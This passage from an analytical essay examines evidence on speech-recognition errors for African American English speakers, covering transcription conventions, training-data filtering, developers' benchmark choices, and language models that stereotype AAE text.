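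Li and colleagues' attempt to improve Whisper points to the same difficulty. They fine-tuned it on half of the CORAAL utterances, which reduced the average WER on other CORAAL utterances from 34 to 27 per cent. On the documentary, however, the fine-tuned model's WER was 82 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the original. A model that had learned AAE in general should have improved on the film too, so this one had apparently learned something particular to CORAAL, such as its transcription style or its way of splitting up speech. An increase this large may also have a technical cause that the researchers did not identify.

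In fine-tuning, they froze Whisper's encoder and changed only the decoder, which produces the text. The seven-point improvement on CORAAL therefore came without any change to how the model represented the speakers' pronunciation. Some of the original errors must have depended on which words the decoder was likely to produce, or on how CORAAL's transcribers wrote down the speech.

### Black and white patients in the same setting

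A better way to deal with recording quality is to record both groups with the same equipment. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, did this during home nursing visits in New York, where the nurse and patient each wore a small wireless microphone. The researchers recruited 16 Black and 19 white patients, but calculated error rates from ten long, clear recordings, five from each group, which contained 860 patient utterances.

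| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general system | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon's medical system | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper large | 75% | 72% |

Both of Amazon's systems had a 17-point gap between the two groups, close to the 16 points in the 2020 study. Different microphones or towns cannot explain it. Amazon's general system did worst on short utterances, but these can't easily explain the gap either, because both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance.

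The gap for Whisper was small enough to be chance, but Whisper did badly on both groups. The researchers had to separate each patient's words from the nurse's, and mistakes at this stage counted as errors. Many such mistakes could have hidden a real difference between the groups.

With five patients in each group, one or two people who were hard to understand could have produced much of the gap. The ten patients had various medical conditions, and one had a disease of the blood vessels in the brain, which can affect speech. Zolnoori and colleagues did not report how many AAE features any speaker used. Their study makes recording quality a less likely explanation for the gap, but it does not separate the effects of race and dialect.

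### The same words in the Pacific Northwest

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) controlled for more factors in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. Their 16 speakers all lived in Washington State and read words from a list in the sentence "write ___ today". This kept the region, wording and recording conditions nearly the same and removed almost all differences in grammar. Four speakers came from each of four groups: Black, white, Mexican American (the researchers use "ChicanX") and Yakama, a Native American people. The researchers ran the commercial systems in 2022.

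| System | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

The gap between Black and white speakers averaged five points, much smaller than in the conversations that Koenecke and colleagues used. IBM's system showed no gap. Reading a list encourages careful speech, so the speakers probably used fewer dialect features than they would in conversation. The remaining gap could come from pronunciation, race, or the particular four people in each group.

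Scott and colleagues attribute the gap in errors to pronunciation, especially of vowels. Many people in the western United States pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, while some Black speakers pronounce them differently. Many Black speakers also pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. In most of the systems, both features coincided with errors more often for Black speakers than for white speakers. But of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the Black speakers, at most 13 coincided with either vowel feature or with a reduced consonant cluster. The features they tracked therefore explain almost none of the errors, and the claim that vowels drive the gap goes well beyond this evidence.

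In *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, the master's thesis from which this work grew, Scott (2023) found that cluster reduction was more strongly associated with errors for Yakama and white speakers than for Black speakers.

### Is the favoured variety white or standard?

White speakers in Washington State had the lowest error rates, or tied for the lowest, in all four systems, which fits the idea that recognisers favour white speech. *Uneven success* (Wassink, 2021), an earlier study of the same region, found a similar order. Wassink's team ran Microsoft's system on conversations, word games and a reading passage from 16 speakers. They counted 1.6 pronunciation-related errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for Black speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican Americans. The differences between white speakers and the last two groups were statistically significant.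 Wassink did not list the difference between Black and white speakers as significant, but the study had only three Black speakers and four white ones.

These results count against any explanation that applies only to AAE, because the systems did as badly or worse on two other groups. They do not show whether the systems favour white speakers or standard speech, because the white speakers in these samples mostly spoke something close to mainstream American English. Separating the two would require testing white speakers of a nonstandard variety.

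Newcastle, in north-east England, is a mostly white city with a distinctive dialect. Mojarad and Tang summarise a 2025 study by Serditova, Tang and Steffens, which found that speech recognition errors there closely followed local dialect features. Pronunciation caused most of the errors, and local words and nonstandard grammar caused the rest. These features explained the errors better than the speaker's age or gender did. Mojarad and Tang also cite a finding that Whisper is more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones.

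So being white does not prevent errors for a speaker whose variety is far from the one the system recognizes best. This supports standard language ideology, or a shortage of data, as an explanation over a bias towards white voices as such. A defender of Flores and Rosa's concept could fairly reply that "white" refers to the group whose speech became the standard, not to every white person. But the system would then be responding to distance from a standard, and not to the speaker's race as a literal reading of the concept requires.

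The Newcastle study also does not rule out an effect of race. Black speakers of AAE might still get more errors than white speakers whose dialect is equally unusual and equally rare in the training data. To find out, researchers would have to test both groups on the same system, matched for dialect density and amount of training data. White people who grew up speaking AAE would be an even better comparison group, because they would use the same dialect features as the Black speakers.

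### Keeping the speech the same and changing the race

These studies compared different speakers, whose voices, accents and recordings all differed at once. None kept the sound constant and varied only the speaker's supposed race, as the photograph experiments did with human listeners. The case against the literal reading therefore rests mainly on indirect evidence, such as the low error rate in Rochester.

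A cleaner test would use one speaker of two dialects, and the professor in *Dialect on Trial* has already made suitable recordings. If researchers ran his recordings in both dialects through a recogniser, the dialect would change while his race and voice stayed the same. A large drop in errors on the mainstream version would show how much dialect matters. Researchers could then compare that version with recordings of several white speakers of the mainstream variety. If the recogniser still made more errors on his speech, his voice itself might be the cause.

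Another test would change the speaker's stated race while keeping the audio the same. Whisper and some newer systems that contain a large language model accept a short written prompt along with the audio. A researcher could submit one recording twice, with a prompt that describes the speaker as Black the first time and as white the second. Any consistent difference between the transcripts would have to come from the racial label.

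A system told that the speaker was Black might do worse by wrongly changing standard sentences into AAE, much as the teacher heard mistakes in "he was". It might also get better at recognising "he a pastor", just as some human listeners understood shortened words faster when they saw a Black face. Either result would show that the system connects race with certain ways of speaking. It would be weaker evidence about ordinary use, because people do not normally type in their race before they dictate a message.

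## How human choices about transcripts, data and tests enter the system

Evidence from speakers suggests that recognition errors depend more on how far speech departs from a standard than on the speaker's race. People set that standard, often through decisions that seem to have little to do with dialect. A transcriber decides whether to write an "is" that the speaker left out, an engineer picks a filter for web pages, and a research team chooses which recordings to report results on. Examining these choices is one way to test the inherited reading, in which a recogniser copies its transcribers, and the institutional reading, in which its makers set one variety as the norm.

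### What counts as a correct transcript

Companies that sell transcripts usually offer two styles. Verbatim transcripts keep every "um", repetition and false start, while non-verbatim transcripts omit them to make the text easier to read. Both are legitimate, since a lawyer may need the hesitations and a magazine editor may not. Neither style determines how AAE grammar is transcribed. A transcriber can keep every "um" and still write "he is a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor".

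The choice changes the score. Suppose that one recogniser outputs the sentence as spoken and another adds the verb:

| Reference transcript | WER of "he a pastor" | WER of "he is a pastor" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "he a pastor" (3 words) | 0 | 1/3, one insertion |
| Tidied: "he is a pastor" (4 words) | 1/4, one deletion | 0 |

The first recogniser scores better than the second when both are measured against the faithful reference transcript, but worse when they are measured against the tidied one. A company that used tidied transcripts to choose between them would release the second recogniser, which rewrites what AAE speakers say.

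Tidied transcripts have a similar effect in training, which penalizes the network by −log p for each token in the transcript, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If the transcript includes "is" and the network gave it a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). If the probability was 0.9, the penalty is only about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network towards writing "is" after "he", even when the speaker didn't say it.

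CORAAL's reference transcripts keep AAE grammar but standardise most pronunciations, so a recogniser is marked wrong both for adding an "is" that the speaker did not say and for writing "tes" when the speaker pronounced "test" that way. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" for "test" and "dat" for "that", though they did not count how often. Some of its apparent errors on shortened words may therefore be accurate records of the sound, but at other times it wrote a different word or nothing at all.

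### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

Professional transcribers disagree about AAE more than one might expect. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, took 27 recordings from CORAAL, about ten hours of speech, and compared six transcripts of them:

| Transcript | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| CORAAL | Linguists familiar with AAE, who could listen to the whole interview |
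| Rev | Transcribers at the company Rev, each working on one section |
| Rev, with accent tag | The same service, with the accent entered as "Other African American" |
| Amberscript | Transcribers at a second company, Amberscript |
| Rev's recogniser | Software |
| Whisper | Software, in a large version |

The researchers measured how much two people's transcripts differed by treating one as the reference and the other as the output. The word error rates ranged from about 10 to 20 per cent. Rev's two human transcripts were the most alike, and those from CORAAL and Amberscript differed most.

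The recognisers' word error rates changed by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. That is large enough to matter for the comparison by Koenecke and colleagues, who took their Black and white speakers from two collections with different transcribers. But a five-point shift would leave most of the 16-point gap they found unexplained.

Heuser and colleagues then used a program to sort the differences by their likely cause. Choices about how verbatim to be, such as whether to keep "uh", accounted for the most differences, and these have little to do with AAE because everyone hesitates. AAE grammar came second, although the program tested for only 17 features and missed others. Contractions and reduced forms such as "gonna" accounted for very little.

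Rev's style guide may be one cause of the grammatical differences. It instructs transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was ...". These two instructions conflict for "he a pastor" if a transcriber takes "English grammar" to mean mainstream English grammar. The guide gives no specific grammar rules, and Rev expects transcribers to know American English grammar or look it up. Heuser and colleagues point out that schools often teach that AAE features are ungrammatical, so many transcribers will have learned to see the missing "is" as a mistake.

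A dominant way of hearing could plausibly enter the data like this without contempt, and without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Heuser and colleagues cite the linguist Mary Bucholtz, who described transcribers "cleaning up" a person's speech as a favour. But all the speakers in their comparison came from CORAAL, so it cannot show whether race affects such favours, for example whether the same transcribers would have left a white speaker's double negative alone.

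### Does the machine copy its transcribers?

Rev trained its recogniser on transcripts from the same pool of transcribers who produced its human transcripts, and they followed the same style guide. The recogniser's output resembled Rev's human transcripts, as expected if recognisers reproduce the habits of the people who transcribed their training data. Verbatim choices accounted for a smaller share of the differences between Rev's recogniser and Rev's standard human transcript than between any other pair. Whisper had more such differences from all the other transcripts.

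The evidence that recognisers copy their transcribers is weaker for AAE grammar. If a recogniser had learned how its transcribers write phrases such as "he a pastor", its output should rarely differ from theirs on those phrases. Yet AAE grammar made up one of the largest shares of the differences between Rev's recogniser and Rev's standard human transcript. That share may be large partly because the two transcripts differ little in other ways. Twenty grammatical differences are 10 per cent of 200 differences but 20 per cent of 100. These results show that a recogniser can learn its transcribers' general style, but they leave open whether it also learns their corrections of AAE.

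An added "is" could also come from word patterns a system has learned, and recent recognisers rely heavily on such patterns. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 study by Magaro and colleagues in which three recent recognisers, including Whisper, outperformed human listeners on coherent sentences. When the researchers scrambled the surrounding words, the recognisers did only about as well as people.

To show that a system learned from transcribers to add the missing verb, researchers would first have to count how often it does so. Mojarad and Tang found that the null copula raised the WER of whole utterances, but they did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. Researchers would then have to connect the added verbs to the transcribers' habits. The clearest way would be to train two copies of a recogniser, one on faithful transcripts and one on tidied transcripts.

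Researchers who cannot retrain a system could check whether it standardises only the forms that its transcribers did. Suppose a company's transcribers usually added "is" where speakers had left it out, but kept "ain't" and double negatives as spoken. Edited prose avoids all three forms, so a recogniser that followed general patterns of written English should change them all, while one that had learned from the transcribers should add "is" and keep the other two. If a recogniser trained on another company's transcripts reproduced the habits of that company's transcribers instead, the pattern would be hard to explain any other way.

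### When tidying is part of the job

People expect a transcript of Swiss German to differ from the speech. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a version of Whisper further trained on subtitles. The speech is in dialect but the subtitles are in Standard German, so the system has to recognise the speech and translate it at the same time. Its WER was 25.6 per cent, but fell to 13.8 per cent when the researchers discounted differences in wording that did not affect the content.

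A recogniser can routinely produce standard text from nonstandard speech, and standardising someone's words does not have to express a low opinion of them. An AAE speaker who is dictating a job application may want the software to write "he is a pastor". The same change is harder to defend in a court transcript, or when the speaker has not asked for it. Standardising can also alter the meaning, since changing "Sue be singing" to "Sue is singing" loses the sense that she sings habitually.

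### The convention can change the apparent gap

Any recogniser scores worse when its output differs in style from the reference transcript. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) scored recognisers against several references in opposing styles. They concluded that published WERs probably greatly overstate how many errors affect the content of what people said.

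*Beyond Single Ground Truth* (2026) shows that the choice of transcription style can change the word error rate (WER) much more for some groups than for others, which matters when comparing groups. The researchers tested recognisers on 30 people with aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech halting, and 29 people without it. Professional transcribers wrote down the recordings in several styles. For one of Rev's systems, the same output had a WER of 9.8 per cent against verbatim references and 17.4 per cent against non-verbatim ones.

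The next table gives the gap in WER, in percentage points, between people without aphasia and those with the less fluent kind.

| System | Gap against verbatim references | Gap against non-verbatim references |
|---|---|---|
| Rev version 2, set to verbatim | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| Rev version 3, set to non-verbatim | 23.6 | 13.8 |

Neither style of reference is fairer in itself. The gap grows when the reference and the output follow different styles, probably because people with aphasia produce more repetitions and false starts, which the two styles treat differently.

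By the same reasoning, a recogniser that adds missing verbs should look fairer to AAE speakers when testers use reference transcripts edited into standard English. A company could then find only a small gap in error rates between AAE speakers and others, even if its product regularly rewrites its customers' grammar. Published tests on CORAAL largely avoid this problem because its references keep AAE grammar. The risk is greater in companies' private tests, whose references outsiders cannot inspect.

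### What the recordings leave out

Faithful transcripts help little if the recordings contain hardly any AAE. *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) reports a search for habitual "be" in four collections widely used to train and test recognisers. Switchboard and Fisher consist of telephone conversations, TIMIT of read sentences, and LibriSpeech of audiobooks. Habitual "be" was far rarer in these collections than in CORAAL and occurred in far fewer transcripts. The words around it were also less varied, so a recogniser would have had little chance to learn that it can occur in many kinds of sentence.

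Mojarad and Tang report that, besides habitual "be", Martin (2022) found low frequencies of two other common forms, "ain't" and the "done" that marks an event as complete, in the same four collections.

These gaps probably have different causes. The volunteers who recorded LibriSpeech read books aloud, so recruiting more Black readers would have added Black voices but little AAE grammar, such as habitual "be". In telephone conversations, the amount of AAE grammar depends more on whom the organisers recruited and how those people chose to speak to a stranger.

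Transcribers may also have hidden some of the AAE. The searches relied on transcripts, so they would have missed any habitual "be" that a transcriber had changed to "is". A low count could therefore mean that AAE speakers were absent, that they shifted towards mainstream speech, or that transcribers changed their words. In each case the recogniser gets few examples of habitual "be", but more recordings would not solve the problem if transcribers kept making the same changes.

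Some evidence connects these collections to recognition errors. DeepSpeech was trained on LibriSpeech, Fisher and Switchboard, and it was one of the systems that Martin and Tang found to be much less accurate on habitual "be" than on other uses of the word. This is consistent with a shortage of habitual "be" in the training data, though nobody trained a second version with more examples for comparison. Mojarad and Tang had also planned to test a Kaldi system trained on LibriSpeech, but its transcripts of CORAAL were too poor to use. Dialect may not be the main reason, since careful reading differs from conversation in any dialect.

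### What filters remove from written text

Recognisers that include a language model also depend on ordinary text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 large text collections and estimated that AAE makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents.

The estimate is good enough to show that AAE is rare in these collections, but not exactly how rare. The researchers found the AAE with a classifier (a program that labels documents) that other researchers had developed using Twitter posts. Three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics then checked 1,054 of the documents it had labelled as AAE. They found AAE features in 45 per cent of the documents to which the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9, where it should have been most reliable. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms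 or musicians' names. The classifier could also miss a few lines of AAE in a long mainstream document.

Deas and colleagues also show how a rule about one thing can affect another. The makers of a collection called C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms, many of them obscene. From the researchers' counts, one can calculate what the list removed:

| | Before the word list | After | Share removed |
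|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents labelled as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The null copula, the omission of "is", was among the most common AAE features before this step and much less prominent afterwards. The list bans only words, but presumably people who leave out "is" in writing are often writing informally, and informal pages contain more swearing. Filtering out obscenity therefore removed much of the AAE grammar that a model could have learned from.

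The filter still did some of what its makers intended by removing many texts that the three AAE speakers considered inappropriate or thought would reinforce stereotypes. Of the remaining texts with AAE features, the speakers judged about half unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these were social media posts in which companies imitated AAE. Without the filter, the collection would have contained more AAE but also more caricatures of it.

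The researchers then tried 16 automatic filters that screen text for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. Among AAE texts, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep CORAAL interviews than song lyrics or tweets. But transcripts of natural conversation are scarce online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects AAE more than the filters do.

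This gives the institutional reading partial support. Developers chose rules that removed AAE disproportionately, but even without those rules they would have found little everyday AAE on the web, because AAE is mainly spoken and schools teach its speakers to write in another variety. That may also result from a language hierarchy, but speech engineers did not create it. The effect on recognisers is also uncertain, because Whisper learned to write largely from the transcripts of its recordings, and outsiders cannot inspect the text used to train many commercial language models.

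### The tests that developers choose

Even a developer with plenty of AAE recordings may not notice errors on AAE without testing for them. In an October 2026 count, Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 developer evaluations considered accent. The evaluations came from ten technical reports covering 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual. The reports on Microsoft's WavLM and on Meta's MMS and Omnilingual included no evaluation that considered accent.

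CORAAL appears in one of the ten reports, OpenAI's for Whisper. Metzger and colleagues do not count it among the 12, so their figure is of little use for assessing AAE in particular. One of the 61 evaluations in the reports tests recognition of AAE.

Testing on a varied collection is not always enough. Meta scored MMS on the whole of Common Voice, which covers many languages, and its average says almost nothing about any one English accent. Another collection, VoxPopuli, has 29 hours of English with various European accents among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, or 1.6 per cent. If a new system's WER on those 29 hours rose by 30 percentage points and nothing else changed, the overall WER would rise by only about half a point:

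0.016 × 30 ≈ 0.5

Developers could easily miss such a change or offset it with a small improvement elsewhere.

### Sixteen systems on eight datasets

Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap between mainstream speech and other accents was closing anyway. They ran all 16 systems on eight datasets that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations. The recordings covered second-language speakers of English, such as native speakers of Vietnamese or Korean, and regional accents of Britain and Ireland. None of the datasets tested AAE.

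In each dataset, a standard accent was compared with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The standard was Mainstream US English in seven datasets and Standard Southern British English in the eighth. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

The gap shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. One contained Vietnamese-accented English, and even the system that did best on that accent had a gap of 10 points. The other contained British and Irish accents, and the gap there generally narrowed but grew again with the latest releases. Omnilingual, the newest system, had a gap of 9.2 points, about the average for the whole period.

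This is good evidence against steady progress, but it doesn't rule out progress on the other six datasets. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a slow or uneven improvement could go undetected.

The researchers also measured setbacks. They took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse on an accent, and averaged the increases in WER:

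mean degradation = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over pairs where the later WER is higher

If four successive systems had word error rates of 20, 12, 18 and 15 per cent, there would be two setbacks, from 12 to 18 and from 12 to 15, with a mean degradation of 4.5 percentage points.

| Dataset | Standard accent | Accent with the most errors |
|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | 3.9 | 11.4 (Vietnamese) |
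| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | 7.5 | 9.8 (Korean) |
| Speech Accent Archive | 11.6 | 11.7 (Korean) |
| OpenSLR83 | 8.4 | 16.5 (Irish) |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | 2.5 | 3.6 (Vietnamese) |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | 1.2 | 3.8 (Cantonese) |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | 2.3 | 11.8 (Nkore) |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | 2.7 | 14.1 (Nkore) |

Setbacks were larger for the less favoured accent every time, though the difference was not significant for the Speech Accent Archive or OpenSLR83. On the second list of hearing-test sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper released before it. NVIDIA's Canary, which leads a public ranking of multilingual recognisers, transcribed one speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", although an earlier version of Whisper had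 got it right.

Metzger and colleagues had predicted this pattern from developers' choice of tests, but other explanations remain possible. High error rates for some accents can vary more than a rate that is already close to zero. The systems also came from different teams with different aims. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so its poor result on English does not necessarily mean that an existing product got worse. For spontaneous speech in L2-Arctic, the mainstream comparison uses only a recording of one of the researchers.

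Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a related pattern across ten models and more than 300 varieties of English. As models grew and became more accurate for native speakers, the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers increased. A relative gap can widen even when error rates fall for everyone. If one group's WER falls from 10 to 4 per cent and another's from 20 to 12, the second group's error rate goes from twice the first's to three times it, although the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.

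### What this implies for AAE

These results cannot show how the gap for AAE speakers changed between 2021 and 2025. A Vietnamese accent in English reflects the sounds of another language, while AAE speakers are usually native speakers of English whose variety also differs in grammar. In seven of Metzger and colleagues' eight datasets, people read prepared text aloud, and a null copula would hardly ever occur in such text. Developers may also have collected more American speech of all kinds over the period, which could have helped AAE speakers without helping speakers in Uganda.

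If setbacks happen because developers do not test on an accent, AAE should be vulnerable too, since only one of the ten reports included a test on it. Running the same 16 systems on CORAAL would check this directly. Part of the analysis should exclude Whisper, or at least examine it separately, because OpenAI tested it on AAE. If Whisper's successors from other companies had larger setbacks on CORAAL than on mainstream conversation, that would greatly strengthen the case for the institutional reading.

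### Ideology or convenience?

A sceptic can explain all these choices without mentioning race. Audiobooks are cheap to use because the text already exists. Applying a list of banned words takes seconds, whereas paying people to read millions of web pages would be prohibitively expensive. CORAAL's linguists put each transcript through several rounds of work, which few companies would pay for. Developers reuse the same benchmarks so they can compare their systems with earlier ones. Metzger and colleagues report that the collections the US Department of Defense funded to advance speech recognition emphasised more speakers, more words and longer recordings. Someone pursuing those goals could neglect AAE without ever thinking about it.

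Cunningham and colleagues call the white listening subject "a dominant perceptual stance", which does not depend on anyone's intention. On this view, choices made for convenience also need explaining. Mainstream text is easy to find because publishers and schools have produced so much of it. Changing "he a pastor" feels easy to a transcriber who was taught that the sentence is wrong, but a native speaker of AAE could write it down as spoken with no extra effort.

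This reply shows that cost is compatible with the institutional reading, but not that the position is specifically white. The same habits disadvantage people with aphasia, Vietnamese speakers of English and Irish people. A concept that covers any default favouring the majority has lost most of its connection to race.

When developers pass over a fairer choice that would cost very little, habit is a better explanation than expense. *Beyond Single Ground Truth* notes that developers could state which transcription convention they used at no cost. Rev already lets customers label an accent as African American, and it could add a sentence about AAE grammar to its style guide fairly cheaply. The clearest example is CORAAL, which is free to download but was not used in nine of the ten reports that Metzger and colleagues examined. Preparing its long interviews for a test takes some work, but hardly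 enough to deter Google or Meta.

It is unclear whether race has anything to do with why developers overlook AAE. OpenSLR83, a collection of British and Irish accents, is openly available like CORAAL, but none of the ten reports used it, which makes it slightly less popular than CORAAL. If developers were avoiding AAE because of who speaks it, one would expect them to use OpenSLR83 more. Two collections are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that developers overlook most speech outside the mainstream, including AAE.

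## How an error comes to count against the speaker

Flores and Rosa's concept of the white listening subject requires a judgement about the speaker. A recogniser that writes "Ben" for "been" makes an error without judging the person who said it. That judgement can come later, when a person or another program uses the transcript. An employer may feed it to a program that grades the speaker, or to a language model that recommends whom to hire. The speaker may also notice the error and conclude that she talks badly.

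### Grading tutors from transcripts

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, examined a grading program that an American tutoring charity already uses. The tutors are recent college graduates who teach maths over video to small groups of ninth-graders. Whisper transcribes the lessons, and a classifier then labels each of the tutor's utterances as one of six "talk moves" or as none. Talk moves are ways of speaking that education researchers associate with good teaching, such as asking "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?" If Whisper dropped the first five words, the classifier would receive only "that the answer is 7/10", and the tutor would probably get no credit for asking one pupil to respond to another.

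The researchers compared 18 Black and 16 white tutors. They matched 6,286 utterances from each group by length, sound quality, and the tutor's pronouns and graduation year. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for the Black tutors and 0.39 for the white tutors.

To test whether these errors affected the grades, Ezema and colleagues used about 3,650 utterances from each group, with 13 tutors in each. Trained coders had labelled the talk moves using human transcripts. The researchers ran the classifier twice, once on the human transcripts and once on Whisper's. The table shows the share of utterances that counted as a talk move.

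| Who or what did the labelling | White tutors | Black tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert coders | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Classifier, using human transcripts | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Classifier, using Whisper's transcripts | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Black tutors lost 5.3 percentage points and white tutors lost 2.4 when Whisper's transcripts replaced human ones. On human transcripts, the odds that an utterance counted as a talk move were 1.56 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors (p = 0.017). On Whisper's transcripts, they were 1.31 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.126). Ezema and colleagues conclude that recognition errors erased the Black tutors' advantage.

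The evidence for that advantage is not very strong. It fell short of statistical significance in the experts' labels (p = 0.091), and the sample had only 26 tutors. The researchers also tested each kind of transcript separately, which does not establish that the advantage shrank by more than chance. The drop in the classifier's accuracy is clearer. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses talk moves or reports false ones, dropped from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors.

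Black tutors therefore got too little credit, but the classifier was not biased against how they talked, since it scored them higher than their white colleagues when given accurate transcripts. When Ezema and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on roughly 8,000 utterances from each group, its WER fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors. With the improved transcripts, the classifier's F1 score rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors, although by another measure it was still somewhat more likely to mislabel what Black tutors said (p = 0.053).

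This looks more like a data shortage with unfair consequences than a listener's low regard for Black speech. The consequences are also limited, because only the tutors' coaches see the results, which they use for training. The same errors would matter much more if a school used the scores to decide whose contract to renew.

### Language models that judge the writer

Some programs react to the dialect itself. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners rate the same speaker speaking two varieties. They gave language models a tweet in AAE or a version of it in mainstream English, inside a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

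Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, use a similar method and express the result as a difference. For a one-token adjective, it is

q(adjective) = log P(adjective | AAE text) − log P(adjective | mainstream text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE text and 0.01 after the mainstream text, q is log 2, or about 0.69. The two texts mean the same thing, so a consistent difference has to come from the dialect.

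Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. In three of the five model families, the adjectives most strongly associated with AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". But when the prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. According to their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the models convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1 per cent when it was in mainstream English.

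These models fit the concept of the white listening subject better than a recogniser does, because their output is a judgement of the person and does not seem to result from failing to understand. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger language models predicted AAE text better but associated it with worse stereotypes. With the Philadelphia court reporters, by contrast, it was hard to tell whether contempt caused the mistakes or followed from them.

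The researchers also tried texts in Appalachian English and texts with random noise. They concluded that a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from the standard, could not adequately explain their results. Most studies of recognition errors lack this kind of comparison.

The finding implies that a lower error rate in speech recognition could lead to a worse judgement of the speaker. A recogniser that accurately transcribes "he a pastor" passes the dialect on to any language model that processes the transcript, whereas adding "is" would partly hide it. Hofmann and colleagues used written tweets, so their experiments do not show how often this happens with speech.

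### Newer models, and the same text under another name

Newer models still show the bias against AAE. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts in both varieties and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" when the text was in AAE.

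| Question | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Formality may partly explain the largest change. Törnberg's AAE texts used spellings such as "gon'" and dropped the "g" from "-ing", which would look informal from any writer, and he did not test casual writing by white people. Formality explains the answers about intelligence less well.

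Törnberg's other experiment resembles the photograph experiments with human listeners. He took 211 short biographies and changed only the person's first name to vary their apparent race. With a distinctively Black name, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. But all 19 were more likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for name discrimination in hiring, which is easy to check for.

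So the models responded to race even when the wording was identical, as Flores and Rosa's theory predicts, but not always to the person's disadvantage. Race also had much smaller effects than dialect. AAE lowered the answers on self-discipline by 15 points, more than twice as much as a Black name did, though the two experiments used different texts. This supports the weaker version of the theory, in which race and linguistic form both matter. Arab, Asian and Hispanic names each lowered the answers on self-discipline by about 3 points, which is some evidence that the models apply a common stereotype to racialised groups, with an additional penalty for Black people.

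Abdullah and Orji tried to separate race from prestige by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices in Nigeria, while many people there and abroad dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Ten models assessed the writer of each text as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than they did mainstream American English. They ranked writers of Nigerian Standard English above writers of mainstream American English as tenants, but below them for closer relationships.

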